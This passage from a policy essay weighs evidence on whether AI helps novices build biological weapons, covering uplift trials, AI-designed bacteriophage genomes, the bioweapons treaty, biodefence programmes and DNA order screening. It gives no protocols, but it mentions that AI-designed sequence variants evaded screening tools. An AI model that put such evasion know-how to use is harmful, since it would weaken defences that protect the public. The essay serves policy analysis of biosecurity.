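Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion on much weaker evidence. The company, which develops AI models, gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a known pandemic virus with either its own model, Beam, or the Chinese model Kimi K3. It concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. This overstates the evidence, because comparing two models can't show whether either is more helpful than the internet. Reflection also acknowledges that the sample was small, one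 participant's result was a significant outlier and the exercise involved no laboratory work.

### Viruses designed with AI

AI has also begun to design whole viral genomes. *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* (IBTimes UK, August 2026) reported on a study in *Science* in which researchers at the Arc Institute in California used a model trained on DNA instead of text. Igiogbe (2026), in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*, identifies the model as Evo 2, trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters. The researchers prompted it with genetic material, built the most promising designs and watched new viruses multiply in bacteria. All of these were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria, and their template was a virus from the sewers of Paris that cannot infect humans.

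The Washington Examiner's *New AI-generated viruses spark biosafety fears* (2026) reported that biosafety experts worried that using AI to generate viruses could lead to a pandemic. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), eukaryote, a blogger with some academic background in bacteriophages, thought the viruses' novelty was exaggerated. The developers had given the model extra training on bacteriophages, including many close relatives of the template, and then prompted it with the start of the template's sequence. eukaryote compared this to training a chatbot on 134 copies of a famous poem, giving it the first line and then praising it for writing poetry.

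The objection diminishes the model's achievement more than the risk, since a variation on a known virus can still be dangerous. A stronger reason for calm is that the experiment did not show whether the same approach would work for viruses that infect people. It also took a skilled team to select, build and test the designs. For now, such models mainly extend what experts can do. GovAI makes the same point about AI agents, which let specialists try far more designs than before.

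### What happens at the bench

Most of the evidence above concerns answers and plans. The largest public trial of AI help with physical laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave a much less dramatic result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without teachers on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

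Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The AI group made more partial progress. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if much of the difficulty was in seeing how to do the work by hand.

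The trial supports part of each side's case. About 62% of the participants learned without a teacher to keep cells growing, so SecureBio is right that beginners can pick up some basic skills in weeks. But only nine of the 153 completed the core sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory and the materials in stock, both of which a terrorist would have to find.

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, challenged the idea that poor laboratory skills explained most of the failures. The researchers reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task, which began with a design problem on the computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as solving the design problem, but only 12 completed the task, so the laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. The new analysis found that only 29 had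 taken a workable design into the laboratory, which raises the success rate there from 21% to as much as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

This makes the trial a poor guide to what current models can do for a novice, but it does not show that a repeat would find large uplift. The 29 people who arrived at a workable design may also have been more capable at the bench, and 17 of them still failed. Better advice would remove one obstacle but leave the other. Only another laboratory trial can measure the combined effect, and Reflection says it has begun such trials for more capable models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to laboratory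 work than questions about figures selected for scientific papers, but the test doesn't measure what a person can do with the answers.

Vogel, who remains sceptical, wrote in an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish foundation, that AI could become a concern for bioweapons development but that the possibility "remains distant". Forecasters also expected danger to grow more slowly than laboratory success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is an opinion, but a reasonable one, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

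GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* likewise concludes that technical barriers make it very unlikely that an individual or very small group could engineer a virus and cause an epidemic, but this judgement does not cover anthrax. The trial of novices is also limited, since it provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and are better at judging the answers.

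## What the weapons treaty and national defences can do

Gerstein ends his book by asking whether a government can influence terrorists' capabilities, motivations or intentions. According to Laurence, Gerstein thought capabilities were the hardest to influence because globalization spreads weapons so widely. He was more hopeful about influencing why groups want to attack and what they decide to do. He therefore advised combining physical protection with persuasion.

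That advice suits groups with something to lose much better than apocalyptic groups, for which Gerstein's own payoff tables gave little basis for advice. Persuasion therefore works best on the people who were least likely to use disease in the first place. Gerstein could reply that physical protection covers the rest, since a group that expects vaccines and quick treatment to blunt an epidemic may choose another weapon even if nobody has changed its beliefs. But that would be an argument for biodefence rather than persuasion, because the vaccines would be the main deterrent.

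### What the treaty bans

The Biological Weapons Convention defines its ban by purpose, forbidding any microbe or toxin whose type or amount makes no sense for peaceful work such as making vaccines. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, credits this breadth with helping the treaty survive fifty years of scientific progress, since a newly engineered microbe falls under the ban just as anthrax does. But anyone checking compliance has to judge intent, because much of the knowledge and equipment has both peaceful and military uses. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2012) warned that secret American biodefence research could provoke an arms race, because other countries cannot tell what it is for.

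A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, a 2002 article in Issues in Science and Technology, called this "a political nonstarter". The UN secretary-general can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack. But inquiries in the early 1980s into the alleged use of chemical and toxin weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan reached no firm conclusion, because the accused countries refused the experts access. Members also agreed to exchange information about vaccine plants, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks, but only 70 of the 139 members sent any between 1987 and 1995, and only 11 took part in every round.

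The treaty binds governments, so it applies to a cult or a lone scientist only through the national laws that members are supposed to pass. By 2002, few members had passed any with criminal penalties. The United States did not make acquiring a biological weapon a crime until 1989, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. In 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep such weapons from non-state groups, but Giordano notes that not all states comply. These laws let the police arrest plotters before an attack. If the Justice Department was right about Ivins, they would have done little to prevent the anthrax letters, because his job gave him lawful access to the spores.

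### The protocol that failed in 2001

Governments tried to add a verification system to the treaty. A panel of their experts studied the question in 1992 and 1993 and concluded that declarations combined with on-site inspections could deter violations. Formal negotiations on a protocol began in July 1997. *Putting Teeth* describes the compromise text that the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed in April 2001. It would have required countries to declare the biodefence and biotechnology facilities that they could most easily divert to making weapons. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random to check the declarations. They could also have gone at short notice to any suspected facility, declared or not.

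The new Bush administration found 37 serious problems with the protocol's text. American officials argued that the protocol would fail to catch violators and would create a false sense of security. They also said it would burden drug and biotechnology companies and might expose biodefence secrets. Supporters conceded that it had flaws, but thought inspections could be intrusive enough to raise confidence and still protect legitimate secrets. The United States withdrew from the negotiations on 25 July 2001, and the other countries quickly decided not to continue without it.

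Each side had a point, because they expected different things from the protocol. A determined government could probably have hidden a small programme from the inspectors, as the Americans said. But inspections that miss some cheating can still make it riskier and more expensive, and the alternative was no inspections at all. The worry about a false sense of security is the least convincing of the American objections. About a dozen countries, including several treaty members, were already suspected of running weapons programmes, so there was little sense of security to begin with.

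The treaty's members met again that November, a few weeks after the anthrax letters. John Bolton, who led the American delegation, accused six countries of violations and declared the protocol "dead". In its place he offered nine voluntary measures, including criminal laws against possessing biological weapons, tighter control of dangerous pathogens and support for the World Health Organization's disease surveillance. On the last day the United States insisted on abolishing the negotiating group. Tóth suspended the conference for a year to stop it from failing completely.

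*Putting Teeth* judged the American measures to be of some use against bioterrorism but inadequate against states. The concession about terrorism is considerable, because better locks on pathogen collections directly help prevent theft, while no terrorist group would have declared its laboratory to an inspector. But each country would apply the measures in its own way, so terrorists could look for the one with the laxest rules. The article therefore proposed a separate treaty to set uniform limits on access to dangerous pathogens.

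### Gerstein's view of the treaty

Laurence goes through the 2009 book chapter by chapter without mentioning the treaty, so it is unclear what Gerstein thought of it at the time. Soon afterwards, Gerstein handled the Pentagon's positions on the treaty, and he then wrote a book about it, *National security and arms control in the age of biotechnology* (Gerstein, 2013). One chapter gives ten reasons why the treaty matters, and another discusses whether to verify it.

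Gerstein (2019) sounded discouraged in *Time to Bolster Global Biological and Chemical Defense Capabilities*. He called a new verification protocol a "non-starter" for the United States and several other countries, which doubt that anyone can verify a ban on dual-use technology. He wrote that the 2016 review conference had achieved nothing tangible on the major issues and that a 2018 meeting had produced only a fund for voluntary contributions. He partly blamed the consensus rule, which lets a few countries block what most of the others support.

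The same article claims that the norms against both biological and chemical weapons had eroded. Gerstein had good evidence that the chemical norm had, including the use of chemical weapons by the Syrian government and Islamic State and the murder of Kim Jong Un's half-brother with a nerve agent. He gave no comparable biological case, relying instead on the spread of the technology and on the disappointing conferences. Neither shows that anyone had become more willing to use disease as a weapon.

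### Negotiations up to December 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's mandate covers "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). Progress was slow, and CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reported that the group's seventh session ended in December 2025 without adopting the final report it was supposed to.

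The ninth session, in August 2026, went better. By its close, delegates had agreed or nearly agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Even the United States and Iran jointly asked for more time on one proposal. The percentage probably makes the deal look closer than it was, since negotiators tend to settle the easy passages first. The verification section only lists what future discussions of verification might cover and does not provide for inspections.

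The more concrete proposals are for two permanent mechanisms, one to follow scientific developments and one to organize international cooperation. The first would address Gerstein's complaint that the 2016 conference missed its chance to deal with the effects of new biotechnology. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) scheduled the tenth session, the last under the group's mandate, for 7 to 11 December. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told delegates on the opening day that the treaty still had no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

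The United States has proposed using AI to assess and monitor compliance. Giordano, writing in December 2025, thought this promising but warned that hostile users could modify the same algorithms to evade the treaty. A more basic problem is that a government that refuses to admit inspectors can also refuse to hand over the data the software needs. The software might detect suspicious patterns in what countries publish and buy, but someone would still have to visit the laboratories and judge what the work was for. Giordano proposes voluntary visits by experts from other countries and a standing technical body to assess disputed laboratories. This is easier to agree on than compulsory inspection, but the poor response to the voluntary exchange of information suggests that the countries of most concern would not take part.

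The list of suspected state programmes has shortened. *Putting Teeth* counted about twelve countries in 2002, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation named seven in 2012: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Russia and Syria. CNAS reported that by 2024 the State Department was expressing concern about the potential capabilities of four: China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The organizations used different standards, and a potential capability is less than an active programme, so the counts do not show how fast the number fell. They are consistent with Leitenberg's claim that the spread of biotechnology had not produced more state programmes. CNAS thought large-scale attacks by states were unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Gerstein gives the same reason for why armies so rarely used them.

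### Sensors, surveillance and medicines

The book's third chapter covers what the United States had done to protect itself. According to Laurence, it describes three federal programmes and leaves the impression that much work remained. BioWatch uses air sensors to look for releases of dangerous agents. BioSense gathers health data to help officials notice unusual outbreaks. Project BioShield buys drugs and vaccines against biological weapons.

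Each programme covers a different stage of an attack. Air sensors can help only when someone releases an agent into the air near one of them. They would have missed the salmonella that the Rajneeshees used in Oregon, and probably the anthrax mailed in 2001. Disease surveillance works however the agent is spread, but only after people fall ill, and it depends on doctors recognizing the disease. In 2001, doctors took nearly three weeks to recognize anthrax in the NBC assistants. Stockpiled medicines can save people whom the other two programmes fail to protect, provided that planners guessed the right disease.

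Surveillance still has much the same weakness. The Belfer Center at Harvard finds that public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. One proposal, reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2026), would put the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in charge of combining surveillance data from all federal departments. This suggests that the data was still not being adequately combined a quarter of a century after the anthrax letters.

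Medicines have received far more money. Annual American funding for research on drugs and other countermeasures rose from about $580 million in 2001 to over $3 billion in 2007, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Gerstein nonetheless complained in 2019 that new treatments took more than a decade to gain a full licence, and that an Ebola treatment from the West African outbreak of 2014–2016 was still in testing. COVID-19 vaccines then reached the public in less than a year under emergency authorization. Much of the usual delay is therefore avoidable, at least when governments spend heavily and the danger is obvious, but even a year would be far too long to wait after an anthrax attack.

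CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded from a workshop that April that the technologies for a strong defence are now largely available but do not yet work together as a system. It also reported renewed interest at the Pentagon in deterring biological attacks. Since attackers would probably act in secret, deterrence would depend on detecting the attack and identifying who was responsible. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends that the government invest in AI for both tasks and for developing medicines.

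### Screening orders for DNA

Gerstein doubted that governments could do much about capabilities, but screening DNA orders is an attempt to limit them. Many laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers, who can turn dangerous customers away. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, proposes making three steps compulsory: checking that the customer is a legitimate researcher, recording every order, and comparing the order with a list of dangerous sequences. The heads of the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening in June 2026, and a federal law has been proposed. Existing American rules have improved screening for federally funded research. They do not bind every private supplier, the Belfer Center notes, so a malicious customer can look for a careless one.

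The list is the weakest part of the scheme. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes research in which protein-design software produced variants of dangerous sequences that screening tools did not reliably catch, a gap the researchers then patched. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists will not be enough once novel organisms become fairly easy to design, a capability it considers well beyond today's AI systems. Customer checks are less vulnerable to this problem because a stranger with no laboratory should fail them whatever the order contains.

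Guerra concedes that some people can grow dangerous organisms without buying DNA. They would include an insider like the one the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters. Screening mainly hinders people who have to buy what they need, which includes most of the novices whom AI might help.

### RAND's layered strategy

Guerra is also the lead author of *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which RAND published in August 2026. The report proposes nine measures, which Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, groups under four aims: managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attacks. One idea is for AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool their warning signs, because together they may see a pattern that none of them could see alone.

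Gerstein sorted attackers by outlook, while RAND's six profiles range from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose science is close to America's. According to ScholarPeer, RAND found that ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, while state programmes are hard to block but easier to deter. Layered defences also suit a government that cannot know which kind of attacker it will face. Gerstein's advice to plan around traditional groups did not solve this problem.

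For terrorists, this is nearly the reverse of Gerstein's order of priorities. RAND's finding agrees better with his payoff tables than with his final chapter's hope of changing terrorists' minds, partly because some capabilities now come from companies that sell DNA or access to AI models and can refuse customers. Gerstein's pessimism still looks right about biological tools and data that anyone can download. Guerra told Owens that these worry her more than companies' private data, and suggested tiers of access that would reserve the riskiest datasets for legitimate scientists. That could work for future datasets, though it would hinder research somewhat, but people would still have the copies they already downloaded.

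Guerra thinks terrorists might still be deterred. She argues that the certainty of being traced and caught would discourage an attack, but this is unlikely to deter a group whose members expect to die. She argues more convincingly that attackers may lose interest if they expect a rapid response to limit the damage. Biodefence had this effect on the apocalyptic group in the game described earlier. Guerra adds that governments must demonstrate their defences in public, for example by containing natural outbreaks quickly, because attackers cannot be deterred by a response they do not know about.

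Several of the strategy's measures are weaker if the United States acts alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. The report also covers only events about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and concentrates on preventing a release rather than coping with one. It therefore leaves out the anthrax attack over which Leitenberg, Danzig and the WMD Commission disagreed widely. Guerra notes that almost all modern bioterrorist attacks have used agents such as anthrax and ricin, which do not spread from person to person. A government that adopted all nine measures would still need antibiotics, alert doctors and secure laboratories for attacks of this kind.
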